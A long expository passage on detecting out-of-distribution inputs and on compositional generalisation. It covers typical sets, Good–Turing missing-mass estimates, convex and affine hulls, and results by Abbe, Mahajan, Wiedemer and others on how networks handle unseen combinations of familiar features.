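Even with categories that everyone accepts, low probability can be a bad test of whether a long sequence is out of distribution. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Any given sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is less probable by a factor of 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, even though 90 is the expected number of heads. A detector that flags the least probable sequences first would therefore flag 100 heads last.

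Yet someone who knows the coin should find 100 heads suspicious. It happens about once in 38,000 attempts, while 13% of attempts give exactly 90 heads, because only one sequence has 100 heads and about 17 trillion have 90.

Information theory handles this with the typical set, which contains the sequences that are about as surprising as sequences from that source usually are. The entropy H of a source is its average surprise per symbol. For a source whose symbols are independent, a sequence x of length N belongs to the typical set if

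|−(1/N) log<sub>2</sub> P(x) − H| < ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user picks. The coin's entropy is 0.469 bits per toss. Every sequence with 90 heads has exactly this average surprise, whereas 100 heads has only 0.152 bits per toss. With ε = 0.2, the typical set consists of all sequences with between 4 and 16 tails. It contains only about one in 770 billion of the possible sequences but has 97% of the probability. The sequence of 100 heads is outside it because it is too predictable.

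Merging all sequences with the same number of heads gives the same verdict. A count of 90 has a probability of 13%, while a count of 100 still has a probability of 2.7 in 100,000, so an ordinary low-probability test now catches the 100 heads. Neither method uses the order of the tosses, so 90 heads followed by 10 tails is as typical as any other sequence with 90 heads, though most people would suspect that something had happened to the coin. Detecting that change would require a description that includes the lengths of runs.

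The tokens in a text are not independent tosses, since each depends on what came before. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version of the result for language models that drops the assumption of independence. At position n, the model has a probability distribution p<sub>n</sub> over the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. They compare two averages over the same text:

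l = −(1/N) Σ log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>n</sub>(y<sub>n</sub>) and h = (1/N) Σ H(p<sub>n</sub>).

Here l is the average surprise of the tokens in a text, and h is the average surprise expected under the model's distributions at the same positions. As a text from the model gets longer, the probability that l and h differ by more than any chosen ε goes to zero. The proof requires all non-zero token probabilities to stay above some fixed minimum, which the paper considers easy to satisfy in practice. The typical set now consists of the texts for which l and h differ by less than ε, and Mudireddy and colleagues show that it is a vanishingly small part of all grammatical texts. They suggest using it to detect model-written text.

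This has two drawbacks as a test of novelty. The theorem is about text that the model generates, so a newspaper article could be atypical just because the model imitates newspapers poorly. And unlike the entropy of the coin, h changes with the text. Suppose a model gets stuck repeating one phrase and gives each next repeated token a probability of 99.9%. The surprise per token is about 0.001 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the entropy at each position is at most 0.03 bits, so l and h are close and a long repetition passes the test. It passes because the model has come to assign the repetition a high probability. The 100 heads failed because the coin's probability of heads stays at 90% however many heads have come up.

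*Locally Typical Sampling* applies the idea to each word separately. Very probable strings can be dull or repetitive, so when generating text it favours strings in which every word carries about as much information as expected under the model's distribution. A string can be typical at every word and still be atypical as a whole. For the coin, heads has 0.152 bits of surprise and tails has 3.32, so heads is much closer to the entropy of 0.469. Picking the most locally typical outcome at every toss would give 100 heads, which is atypical as a sequence.

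### Absence from the sample

A more direct test is to search the training data for the input and flag it if it is absent. This works well for colours and shapes but not for sentences, because it would flag almost all new text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, strings of 20 tokens. The Pile contains at most 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> of them, about one for each of its tokens. Most of the possible strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> strings, about 300 million times as many as the Pile could contain.

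It's more useful to know the missing mass of all the unsampled values together, which equals the chance that the next draw from the source will be something new. One can estimate it without knowing the distribution. Take n independent draws, set one of them aside, and check whether its value appears among the other n − 1. It's new relative to the others exactly when its value occurs once in the whole sample. If we do this for every draw in turn, the share that turn out to be new is

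N<sub>1</sub>/n,

where N<sub>1</sub> is the number of values that occur exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which gets its name from the statistician I. J. Good and his wartime colleague Alan Turing.

On average, N<sub>1</sub>/n slightly overestimates the missing mass, by no more than 1/n. A value with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the expected missing mass is Σ p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, summed over all values. The same value occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, so the expected value of N<sub>1</sub>/n is Σ p(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, which is the expected missing mass for n − 1 draws.

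In the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the bird", three of the 11 words ("cat", "and" and "bird") occur only once, so the estimate is 3/11. Counting sequences of two or three words instead of single words gives higher estimates.

| Length of run | Runs in the sentence | Runs that occur once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Two words | 10 | 6 | 60% |
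| Three words | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Neighbouring words are not independent draws, and 11 words are far too few for a reliable figure, but the pattern matches the one in Merrill and colleagues' search of the Pile. If their new documents come from the same source as the Pile, the share of runs they found to be new directly measures the missing mass. For runs of ten tokens, that share was 98%.

The estimate is coarse when new values are rare. A sample of 1,000 pictures from the second program usually has none of its four rare objects. All six common pairs then occur many times, so N<sub>1</sub> and the estimated missing mass are both zero, though the true missing mass is 0.04%. If one green cube turns up, the estimate jumps to 0.1% and the true figure falls to 0.03%. Zero is also the correct estimate for the program that can draw only six pairs, so the estimate can't show whether a missing green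 cube is unsampled or outside the support. It also gives only a total, not how that total divides among a green cube, a yellow cube and everything else.

The missing mass is more helpful for judging a whole test set than a single input. Suppose the estimated missing mass is 0.1%, and 50 of 1,000 test pictures show objects that are absent from the training data. We would expect about one such picture without a distribution shift, so 50 are strong evidence of one. But if the missing mass for ten-token runs is 98%, a test set in which 98% of the runs are new gives no such evidence.

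One might hope that a trained language model could settle which unseen strings lie outside the support, by giving them a probability of zero. The standard design rules this out. At each position the network computes a score z<sub>i</sub> for every token i in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>.

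The softmax gives every token a positive probability, because the exponential of any finite number is above zero. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so it is also positive. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than 30 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, no token's probability is below e<sup>−30</sup>/50,000, or about 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. Every string of 20 tokens then has a probability of at least 10<sup>−355</sup>. A computer may round such a number down to zero, which is one reason programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Some methods of generating text discard unlikely tokens, but that is a separate step after the softmax.

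So every string of vocabulary tokens is in the support of the model's own distribution. This is not evidence about the source of the training data. A softmax model trained on captions from the first program would give "green cube" a positive probability, although the program can't produce that phrase. For images, Le Lan and Dinh similarly note that deep density models spread probability over the whole input space, and that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to two separate sets of images makes their supports overlap.

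### The convex hull

Geometry might seem to offer a test that does not need a distribution at all. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents. For points on a flat sheet, it's the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A point x lies in the hull of x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>N</sub> if it is a weighted average of them,

x = λ<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>N</sub>x<sub>N</sub>,

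with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as the case in which a new input lies in the hull of the training data, and extrapolation as the case in which it does not. This fits the earlier example of the temperature readings.

With many variables, almost every new input counts as extrapolation. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a theorem from 1988 implies that a new point will probably fall outside the sample's convex hull unless the sample has more than about 2<sup>d/2</sup>/d points. For d = 100, this is about 11 trillion. Ruis (2021), in a blog post that reproduces the simulations, reports that ten training points in two dimensions give a new point roughly an even chance of lying in the hull, but that in seven dimensions this takes about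 250.

Even when data vary in only a few ways, as real images may, the number of training points needed can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the space. Balestriero and colleagues found this for points along a single curve that bends through a higher-dimensional space. The number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, and a winding curve can require all the dimensions.

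Balestriero and colleagues also looked at a trained network, which represents each ImageNet photograph by an embedding of 512 numbers. When they took ten of these numbers at random, 90% of the test images were in the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They conclude that whether an input is in the hull is not a useful indicator of how a model will generalise, since networks classify images outside the hull well.

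Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, draw a milder conclusion from similar findings. All the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, were outside the hull, by 1% to 27% of its diameter. When they replaced each test image with the nearest point in the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, so the part of an image outside the hull contains much of what identifies the object. They reserve "extrapolation" for inputs within the scope of the training data, because nobody expects a network that learned from CIFAR-10 to classify X-rays. This restriction is sensible, but the scope has to come from the task, since X-rays and ordinary test photographs are both outside the hull.

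For discrete features, the result is stronger and holds in any dimension. One-hot encoding, the usual way to turn categories into numbers, gives each value its own position and writes a 1 there if the value is present and a 0 if it isn't. With the order red, blue, green, cube, sphere, cone, a green cube becomes (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Each vector is a corner of a binary cube, the set of points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Balestriero and colleagues use the corners of such cubes as a dataset in which every point is outside the hull of the others.

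Suppose a corner v is a weighted average of some corners, all with positive weights. Wherever v has a 1, the entries of those corners must average to 1, and since no entry exceeds 1, they must all equal 1. By the same reasoning, wherever v has a 0, their entries must all equal 0. Every corner in the average therefore matches v in every position, so it is v. This means a corner lies in the hull of the training data only if it is one of the training points.

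For binary or one-hot features, the hull test gives the same answer as searching the training data. A red cube is in the hull, but a green cube, a yellow cube and any sentence missing from the training data are outside it. This equivalence depends on the weights being non-negative. With subtraction, the vector for a green sphere, minus the vector for a blue sphere, plus the vector for a blue cube, equals the vector for a green cube. Proofs of some theorems about unseen combinations use this fact.

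Distance from the hull gives a little more information than the yes-or-no test. The green cube is 0.87 from the hull of the six training pairs. The yellow cube, encoded with an extra position for yellow, is 1.19 away, so in this example the unseen value is farther out than the unseen combination. But these distances can be very small for long inputs. If inputs have 100 yes-or-no features and the training data includes every corner of the 100-dimensional cube except one, the missing corner is only 0.1 from the hull, while the cube's diameter is 10.

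The hull test also depends on how the values are encoded, while their probabilities do not. Suppose someone codes cube as 1, sphere as 2 and cone as 3, and trains a model only on cubes and cones. The sphere's code is the average of the other two, so it lies inside the hull even though the model never saw a sphere in training. If sphere and cone exchange codes, the sphere falls outside the hull and counts as extrapolation instead of interpolation, although the probability of each shape is unchanged.

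## Theorems about unseen combinations of seen features

If color and shape are each encoded as one-hot vectors, a green cube equals a green sphere minus a blue sphere plus a blue cube. If a model's output follows the same arithmetic, its outputs for those three familiar objects determine its output for the green cube, even if it has never seen one. Several theorems build on this idea, with different assumptions about the task and the model.

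Some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about each coloured shape, and the training data give the answers for the six familiar pairs. The red sphere, the blue cone and the green cube have eight possible sets of answers, all consistent with the training data. If each set is equally likely, every method of guessing gets 1.5 of the three right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

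The statistician Rune Christiansen and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for causal models. They call a change to a system a support-extending intervention if it produces inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Two functions can agree on the training support and still differ by any amount on the new inputs, so no learning method can guarantee a small error there without a restriction on the class of functions. A restriction is strong enough if any two allowed functions that agree on the training support also agree on the new inputs. Allowing only straight lines is strong enough, because two points determine a line, but allowing all continuous curves generally isn't.

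The same uncertainty affects a green cube that is merely unsampled, since the pictures in hand don't determine its answer either.

### Compositional support

A natural requirement is that nothing in the test should contain an unseen value. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, call this compositional support. If z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>K</sub> are the components of an input, P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution, then P has compositional support with respect to Q if

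supp P(z<sub>k</sub>) = supp Q(z<sub>k</sub>) for every k,

where supp stands for the support. In other words, each component taken alone has the same possible values in training and in the test. The six familiar pairs have compositional support with respect to all nine, because every colour and every shape occurs among the six. Adding a yellow cube to the test would violate the condition.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested two networks on pictures of two sprites, which are simple figures such as triangles and circles. Five numbers gave each sprite's horizontal position, vertical position, shape, size and colour. The networks had to draw the picture from all ten numbers. The "monolithic" network processed them together. The "compositional" network drew each sprite separately and then combined the two drawings with a fixed formula that lets one sprite cover the other. In the main experiment,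 the training pictures kept one sprite in a standard configuration while the other varied freely, and the test pictures covered all combinations. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect drawings and 0 for a network that does no better than always drawing the average picture.

| Training pictures | Network | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all combinations | Monolithic | 0.931 | 0.931 |
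| Random, from all combinations | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One sprite in a standard configuration | Monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite in a standard configuration | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The monolithic network could draw such pictures when its training data covered the full range. The restricted training set still included every individual sprite, but the network trained on it did worse on the full range than a network that ignores its input. So compositional support is not enough for an arbitrary model. The compositional network succeeded with the same data because its structure ruled out most of the wrong functions. The researchers had helped it a lot by building in the correct rule for combining the sprites. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that for language nobody knows this rule in advance, and a model would have to learn it.

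Their theorem gives conditions that guarantee success. The model must combine its components by the same rule as the source, fit the training distribution exactly, and have training data with compositional support. The data must also be varied enough to reveal each component. If one sprite always hides part of another, for example, the model cannot learn what the hidden part looks like. When the researchers left out some positions of a sprite, the score over all combinations fell to 0.895, with the errors exactly where the gap was. When they kept the sprites so close together that part of the one behind never showed, the score fell to 0.589. The conditions are not necessary, since the network still scored 0.979 with another way of overlaying the sprites that violated the requirement of varied data.

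The theorem does not carry over directly to colour names or words, because its proof uses derivatives, which measure how the picture changes when a component changes slightly. This works for a sprite's position, which can shift slightly to the left, but not for a shape category that switches from cube to sphere with no values in between.

This affects which training sets are good enough. In one successful experiment, the training data formed a broad diagonal strip, so each setting of one sprite occurred with a range of similar settings of the other. Neighbouring parts of the strip overlap, so the data show the effect of each small change, and these effects add up to the effect of a large one. The discrete counterpart of a diagonal is a training set containing a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cone. No two of these objects share a colour or shape, so the data don't show what happens when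 only the colour changes.

### When the seen pairs determine the rest

Suppose a toy shop charges one amount for a shape and another for its paint. A blue cube costs 5, a blue sphere 6 and a green sphere 10. The two spheres show that green paint costs 4 more than blue paint, so a green cube must cost 5 + 4 = 9. Written as a formula, with f for the price,

f(green cube) = f(green sphere) − f(blue sphere) + f(blue cube) = 10 − 6 + 5 = 9.

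The three prices don't determine how much of the 5 is for the cube and how much is for the blue paint, but the answer is 9 however the 5 is split. Here, "additive completion" means filling in missing pairs this way.

It fails if the shop lists only a red cube at 3, a blue sphere at 6 and a green cone at 13. Every colour and every shape appears, so the list has compositional support. If red paint costs 2, a cube 1 and green paint 8, then a green cube costs 9. If red paint is free, a cube costs 3 and green paint still costs 8, the red cube still costs 3, but a green cube costs 11. The list doesn't determine the prices of the other five unlisted toys either.

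A graph shows what went wrong. It has a dot for each colour and each shape, and a line connects a colour to a shape if the training data contain that pair. With the first three prices, a path leads from green to sphere to blue to cube. Alternately adding and subtracting the prices along this path gives the price of a green cube, and the same method works for any colour and shape connected by a path. If the graph has separate pieces, we can raise the price of every colour in one piece and lower the price of every shape in it by the same amount. This changes no known price, but it changes the price of any pair that joins this piece to another. The training data therefore determine the price of every missing pair if and only if the graph is connected.

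A small number of pairs can meet this condition. A connected graph of three colours and three shapes needs only five links. With 10,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns, 100 million pairs are possible, but if each adjective always contributed the same amount to the result, 19,999 well-chosen pairs would determine the rest.

The six familiar pairs form a ring, from red to cube, blue, sphere, green, cone and back to red. The ring has one more link than it needs to stay connected, so we can check the assumption that prices add up. If a red cube costs 3, a green cone 13 and a red cone 7, then the other way around the ring also gives 13 − 7 + 3 = 9 for a green cube. If the shop added a surcharge of 2 to red cones, this route would give 7 instead of 9, and the disagreement between the two routes would show that the prices are not additive.

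But if the surcharge applied only to green cubes, all six known prices would stay the same and both routes would still give 9, although the true price might be 12. Statisticians call such a surcharge an interaction, because the effect of the colour depends on the shape. The phrase "red herring" also contains an interaction. No amount of data about familiar pairs can rule out an interaction that affects only the missing ones.

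Some tasks depend entirely on how the features interact. Suppose a model should output +1 if two colours are the same and −1 if they differ, and it is trained on red–red, red–blue and blue–red. Additive completion gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for blue–blue, which is further from the correct answer of +1 than the −1 it gives for pairs that differ.

### The affine hull

Prices are single numbers, whereas a photograph contains thousands of them, and the pixels of a bird and a beach don't simply add up. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, apply additive completion to a different quantity. Their running example is Waterbirds, a dataset with two types of bird (waterbirds and landbirds) and two backgrounds (water and land). The training data include every combination except waterbirds on land. They assume that the probability density of a picture x, given its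 attributes z = (z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>m</sub>), has the form

p(x | z) = exp(−E<sub>1</sub>(x, z<sub>1</sub>) − … − E<sub>m</sub>(x, z<sub>m</sub>)) / Z(z).

Each E is an "energy", a score for how badly the picture fits one attribute value, and Z(z) makes the total probability equal to 1. The picture has a high density only if it fits all its attributes. Because the energies are added together, the log-density for waterbirds on land equals the log-density for landbirds on land, minus that for landbirds on water, plus that for waterbirds on water, apart from a constant that does not depend on the picture.

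With more attributes, one needs a general way to find the combinations for which this works. Mahajan and colleagues define the discrete affine hull of the training combinations as the set of valid combinations whose one-hot vectors satisfy

σ(z) = α<sub>1</sub>σ(z<sup>(1)</sup>) + … + α<sub>k</sub>σ(z<sup>(k)</sup>), with α<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>k</sub> = 1.

Here σ(z) is the one-hot vector for the combination z, and z<sup>(1)</sup> to z<sup>(k)</sup> are the combinations in training. The affine hull differs from a convex hull only in allowing negative weights. These let it contain unseen combinations, which the convex hull of one-hot vectors never contains.

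They prove that if a model of this additive form has the correct density for every combination in training, it also has the correct density for every combination in the affine hull. Some models of the same form fit the training data perfectly but are wrong outside the hull. For two attributes, they show that the hull contains exactly the pairs of values connected by a path of training combinations. If the training set contains only a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cone, the hull contains only those three combinations.

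The hull grows quickly as random combinations are added. For m attributes with d values each, more than 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) random combinations are enough for the hull to contain every combination with probability at least 1 − 1/c. For five attributes with ten values each, 1,661 random draws from the 100,000 combinations give a probability of at least 90%. A set chosen to avoid certain pairings may do much worse, as the three toys show.

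An ordinary classifier that predicts both attributes learns to give waterbirds on land a probability of zero, because the combination never occurs in training. Mahajan and colleagues first train a classifier with additive scores. They then replace the training frequencies of the combinations with equal ones and recalculate a constant for each combination from the training data. To test the method, they removed one combination at a time from the training sets of several benchmarks and measured each method's accuracy on its worst combination. On Waterbirds, their method scored 78.7% and ordinary training 43.0%. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the scores were 58.7% and 7.5%.

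Part of this gap exists even when no combinations are missing. On Waterbirds, ordinary training then scored only 62.3%, against 86.0% for the additive method, probably because some combinations are rare in that dataset. On MultiNLI, ordinary training scored 68.0% with no combinations removed, so the missing combinations seem to account for nearly all of its large drop there.

The theorem also assumes that every possible picture has a positive density under every combination. A photograph of a waterbird on land then has a positive, if tiny, density as a very strange photograph of a landbird on land. The photograph is therefore inside the support of the training distribution when described as an array of pixels, but outside it when described by its combination of attributes.

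### What networks do when nobody builds in the rule

Mahajan and colleagues choose a model that adds up scores because they assume the world works this way. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, ask which answers standard networks give by default, whether or not they are right. In their setting, "generalization on the unseen", the learner is trained on every input in one part of the domain and none from the rest, and it fits the training data perfectly. More examples from the seen part could not help, so the answers elsewhere depend only on the tendencies of the network and its training method.

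The features in this work are Boolean, with the two values +1 and −1. Any function of such features is a polynomial in which no feature has a power above one, since x² is always 1. The majority vote of three people, for example, is

Maj(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) = ½(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>).

Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then at least one of 1 − x<sub>1</sub> and 1 − x<sub>2</sub> is zero in every example, and so is their product:

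(1 − x<sub>1</sub>)(1 − x<sub>2</sub>) = 0.

This is a vanishing polynomial, meaning one that equals zero on all the training data but not everywhere. Multiplying it by any function and adding the result to the majority function leaves every training answer unchanged. Abbe and colleagues call any function that fits the training data an interpolator, and every interpolator can be made this way.

They use the degree profile to predict which interpolator a network learns. The degree of a term is the number of features multiplied in it. The profile lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from highest to lowest, which gives (¼, 0, ¾, 0) for the majority function. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller value at the first entry where they differ. The min-degree interpolator is the one with the lowest profile, and it is always unique.

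For the three voters, multiplying the vanishing polynomial by x<sub>3</sub>/2 and adding the result cancels the term of degree three. This leaves

½(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + 2x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>),

with the profile (0, ½, 1½, 0). It agrees with the majority function on all six training patterns but not on the other two:

| Votes of 1, 2 and 3 | True majority | Min-degree interpolator |
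|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −3 |

When the first two voters both vote no, the learned function outputs voter 3's vote, which gives the wrong result if voter 3 votes yes. The training data offers some support for this rule, because voter 3 decided the result whenever the first two voters disagreed.

Additive completion gives these same numbers. With voter 3 fixed at +1, the three training patterns for the other two voters all have the answer +1, so the missing one gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With voter 3 at −1, it gets −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. Another of their examples is the product x<sub>0</sub>x<sub>1</sub>, which is +1 if two features match and −1 if they differ, with the pattern (−1, −1) missing. The min-degree interpolator is x<sub>0</sub> + x<sub>1</sub> − 1, which gives −3 for the missing pattern, as in the task of comparing colours. A network with this bias therefore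 learns a function with no interactions between features unless the training data require them.

A learned function can be wrong on every unseen combination even when every pair of values appears in training. Abbe and colleagues use the function x<sub>0</sub>x<sub>1</sub> − 1.25x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + 1.5x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>0</sub> and train only on inputs for which x<sub>0</sub>x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> = 1. Training then includes all four settings of any two features but only half of the triples. On the training data x<sub>0</sub>x<sub>1</sub> always equals x<sub>2</sub>, and the other products simplify in the same way, so the min-degree interpolator is x<sub>2</sub> − 1.25x<sub>0</sub> + 1.5x<sub>1</sub>. On the missing triples x<sub>0</sub>x<sub>1</sub> equals −x<sub>2</sub>, and the other products also change sign, so the learned function always gives the negative of the true answer.

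The same reasoning explains some failures on longer inputs. Suppose the target is the product of three features, and the training examples contain at most one −1. The function x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> − 2 fits them all, but it gives −3 instead of +1 when two features are −1. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s as a kind of length, and prove that the min-degree interpolator for a product of many features can have enormous errors on "longer" inputs.

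### Unseen domains and unseen data

When there are many features, a sample can miss almost every possible input yet still include every combination of the features that the target depends on. One hundred voters can produce about 10<sup>30</sup> different ballots, so a sample of 1,000 random ballots misses virtually all of them. But if the target depends only on voters 1, 2 and 3, each of their eight voting patterns appears about 125 times in the sample.

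Abbe and colleagues define the unseen domain as all inputs on which the relevant features form a pattern that never occurs in training. They say this definition makes sense because the target is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few features. Sparsity separates an unseen domain, which has a structure, from data that random sampling happened to miss. In the sample of 1,000 ballots, voters 1 and 2 should both vote −1 about 250 times, so if they never do, chance is not a plausible explanation.

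If the target depends on all 100 votes, the distinction disappears, because the relevant pattern is then the whole ballot, and even a perfectly random sample is missing nearly every possible ballot. This may be the paper's most useful idea for deciding when a long text is new in a way that matters, which depends on how many of the text's features the task uses. A new film review may count as familiar when a model only has to classify it as positive or negative, but not when the model has to reproduce its argument.

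### Which models have the bias

The most general proof covers the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the outgoing weights. If the outgoing weights start at zero, gradient descent reaches the interpolator with the smallest sum of their squares. With d input features, a term of degree k requires this sum to be at least of the order of d<sup>k</sup>, so when d is large, minimizing the sum favors the lowest degree that fits. The proof applies to sparse targets in the limit of infinitely many hidden units and input features, and it restricts the function that each hidden unit computes. For the ReLU, a very common choice that sets negative numbers to zero, the bias toward low degree holds only in a weaker form.

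Abbe and colleagues also prove results for two types of linear network, but only for a linear target when one feature has the same value throughout training. That feature's other value never appears in training, so these results concern an unseen value, whereas the green cube is an unseen combination of seen values.

The results for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are only experimental. The researchers trained small Transformers from scratch on 15 Boolean features, letting every position use information from every other. On three test functions, the Transformers learned functions very close to the min-degree interpolator. Traditional multi-layer networks came less close, keeping part of the higher-degree terms.

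The bias became less reliable when each position could use only earlier positions and the network had no explicit information about the order of the features. When the target was a product of two features, one of them frozen at +1 in training, the network kept about half of the true product for two of the eight placements tested. Adding the information about order reduced this to 17% in one case and almost nothing in the other. Language models that generate text usually work from left to right, so it would be risky to assume that they share the bias found in the main experiments. The bias can also weaken when all features are relevant. A Transformer almost recovered the true product of four features, one of them frozen, but no longer did so once the researchers added a few irrelevant features.

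Most discrete features have more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, show that the numbers used to encode these values can then change the result. In one of their examples, a model learns to multiply two whole numbers but sees only cases in which at least one of them is 1. In these cases x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> equals x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1, so a model with the min-degree bias would answer 6 for 3 × 4. In their experiments, Transformers sometimes learned the minimal-degree interpolator and sometimes one of higher degree.

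They also prove that the bias toward low-degree solutions can fail even for a trivial task. The right answer is always 1, the first feature is always 1 in training, and the other features each have at least three values. The lowest-degree solution is to output 1 regardless of the input, which is correct. But a random features model whose hidden units compute (1 + x)² approaches the function 0.4x<sub>1</sub> + 0.6, which gives 1 in training but 0.2 if the first feature changes to −1.

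The min-degree bias returns for random features models if the values are encoded as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. It also returns, for any real-valued inputs, if the random weights are small enough and the hidden units compute a suitable polynomial. The bias therefore depends on the encoding, as the convex hull does, and a model may extend a pattern in the simplest way when an engineer codes red, blue and green as three points on a circle but not when the engineer codes them as 1, 2 and 3.

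### A condition on every step

A different approach is to check whether each step of a computation is familiar, even though the whole input is new. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li (2025) claims to give a necessary and sufficient condition for a model to provably generalise to unseen combinations. The model's steps must have the same structure as a correct way of solving the task. Each intermediate result must also determine the corresponding result in the correct solution, and have no more distinct values than that result.

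Li illustrates this with the task of computing x<sub>1</sub> ⊕ x<sub>2</sub> ⊕ x<sub>3</sub>, where each variable is 0 or 1 and ⊕ gives 1 if its two operands differ and 0 if they match. Training includes every combination of values except 100 and 110. A suitable model first computes an intermediate value h from x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> and then combines h with x<sub>3</sub>.

If h has a separate value for each of the four settings of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, the model can fit the training data and still fail. In training, its last step received the value for "10" only together with x<sub>3</sub> = 1, so its output for 100 could be anything. If h has just two values, fitting the training data requires "10" to share a value with "01", and "11" to share one with "00". The last step then receives the same values for 100 as it did in training for 010, and gives the right output,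 1. Similarly, it receives the same values for 110 as for 000 and outputs 0.

The proof that the condition is sufficient goes through the steps of the computation in order and shows that each repeats a step from training. Li verified the result with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This rules out logical errors, but it can't show that the assumptions are reasonable.

The theorem's claim of necessity is weaker than it sounds, because it does not show that a successful model must discover the one true structure of a problem. The claim assumes that if a model provably generalises, every step in the test has already received the same inputs in training, "or an equivalent condition holds". If this assumption holds and the model answers correctly, the model's own computation counts as a correct way of solving the task, so the structure it has to match can be its own.

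In the toy shop, a green cube costs 9, a price that does not appear in training. A model that only repeats familiar steps can't produce this price, because its last step has never output 9. Additive completion gives the right price without having seen 8 + 1, because it assumes that the last step is addition. The shop is therefore a counterexample to necessity, unless this assumption counts as an "equivalent condition".

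### Similarity to the training examples

Samuel Lippl and Kimberly Stachenfeld study kernel models, which predict by adding up the training examples, each weighted according to its similarity to the new input. In their theory, similarity depends on which components two inputs share. They find that such a model assigns a value to each combination of components seen in training and adds up the values that apply to the new input. With only two components, such as colour and shape, the prediction for an unseen pair is therefore a value for the colour plus a value for the shape, even if the model can store arbitrary answers for the training pairs.

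This makes some tasks impossible. Suppose a model judges whether two colours are the same, and its training data includes red and blue paired with other colours but none of the four ordered pairs made only from red and blue. Let r and b be the values it adds for red and blue in the first position, and r′ and b′ the values it adds for them in the second. To get all four pairs right, r + r′ and b + b′ must be positive, while r + b′ and b + r′ must be negative. But the first two sums add up to r + b + r′ + b′, and so do the last two, so this total would have to be both positive and negative.

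Predictions can also be wrong when a task is additive. We can again use the prices of the blue cube, the blue sphere and the green sphere, and measure similarity by the number of shared features, plus a bonus if two toys are identical. Without the bonus, the weights that fit the three prices are 3.25, −1.5 and 5.75. A green cube shares one feature with the blue cube, none with the blue sphere and one with the green sphere, so its predicted price is 3.25 + 5.75 = 9.

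| Bonus for an identical toy | Predicted price of a green cube |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 |
| 0.01 | 8.90 |
| 0.1 | 8.09 |
| 1 | 4.71 |

All four models reproduce the three known prices exactly, so their performance on the training data doesn't distinguish them. The bonus lets a model store part of each price as specific to that toy instead of attributing it to the colour and the shape, and that part is missing from the model's prediction for a new toy. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In the random features model of Abbe and colleagues, the corresponding bonus shrinks relative to the effect of single features as the number of input features grows, which is why their theorem requires that number to go to infinity.

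## Experiments with unseen words and unseen sentence structures

The theorems establish what a model can infer about an unseen combination once someone has listed the components and made assumptions about the task. To test how trained networks handle sentences, researchers have built small artificial languages in which they know every possible sentence and choose which ones to leave out of training. A word that never occurs in training would make a poor test, because nothing in the data would give its meaning. The "new" words in these experiments therefore do occur in training, usually in a single kind of sentence, and researchers then test them in other kinds. This means the experiments test unseen combinations rather than unseen values.

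### A verb that appears only by itself

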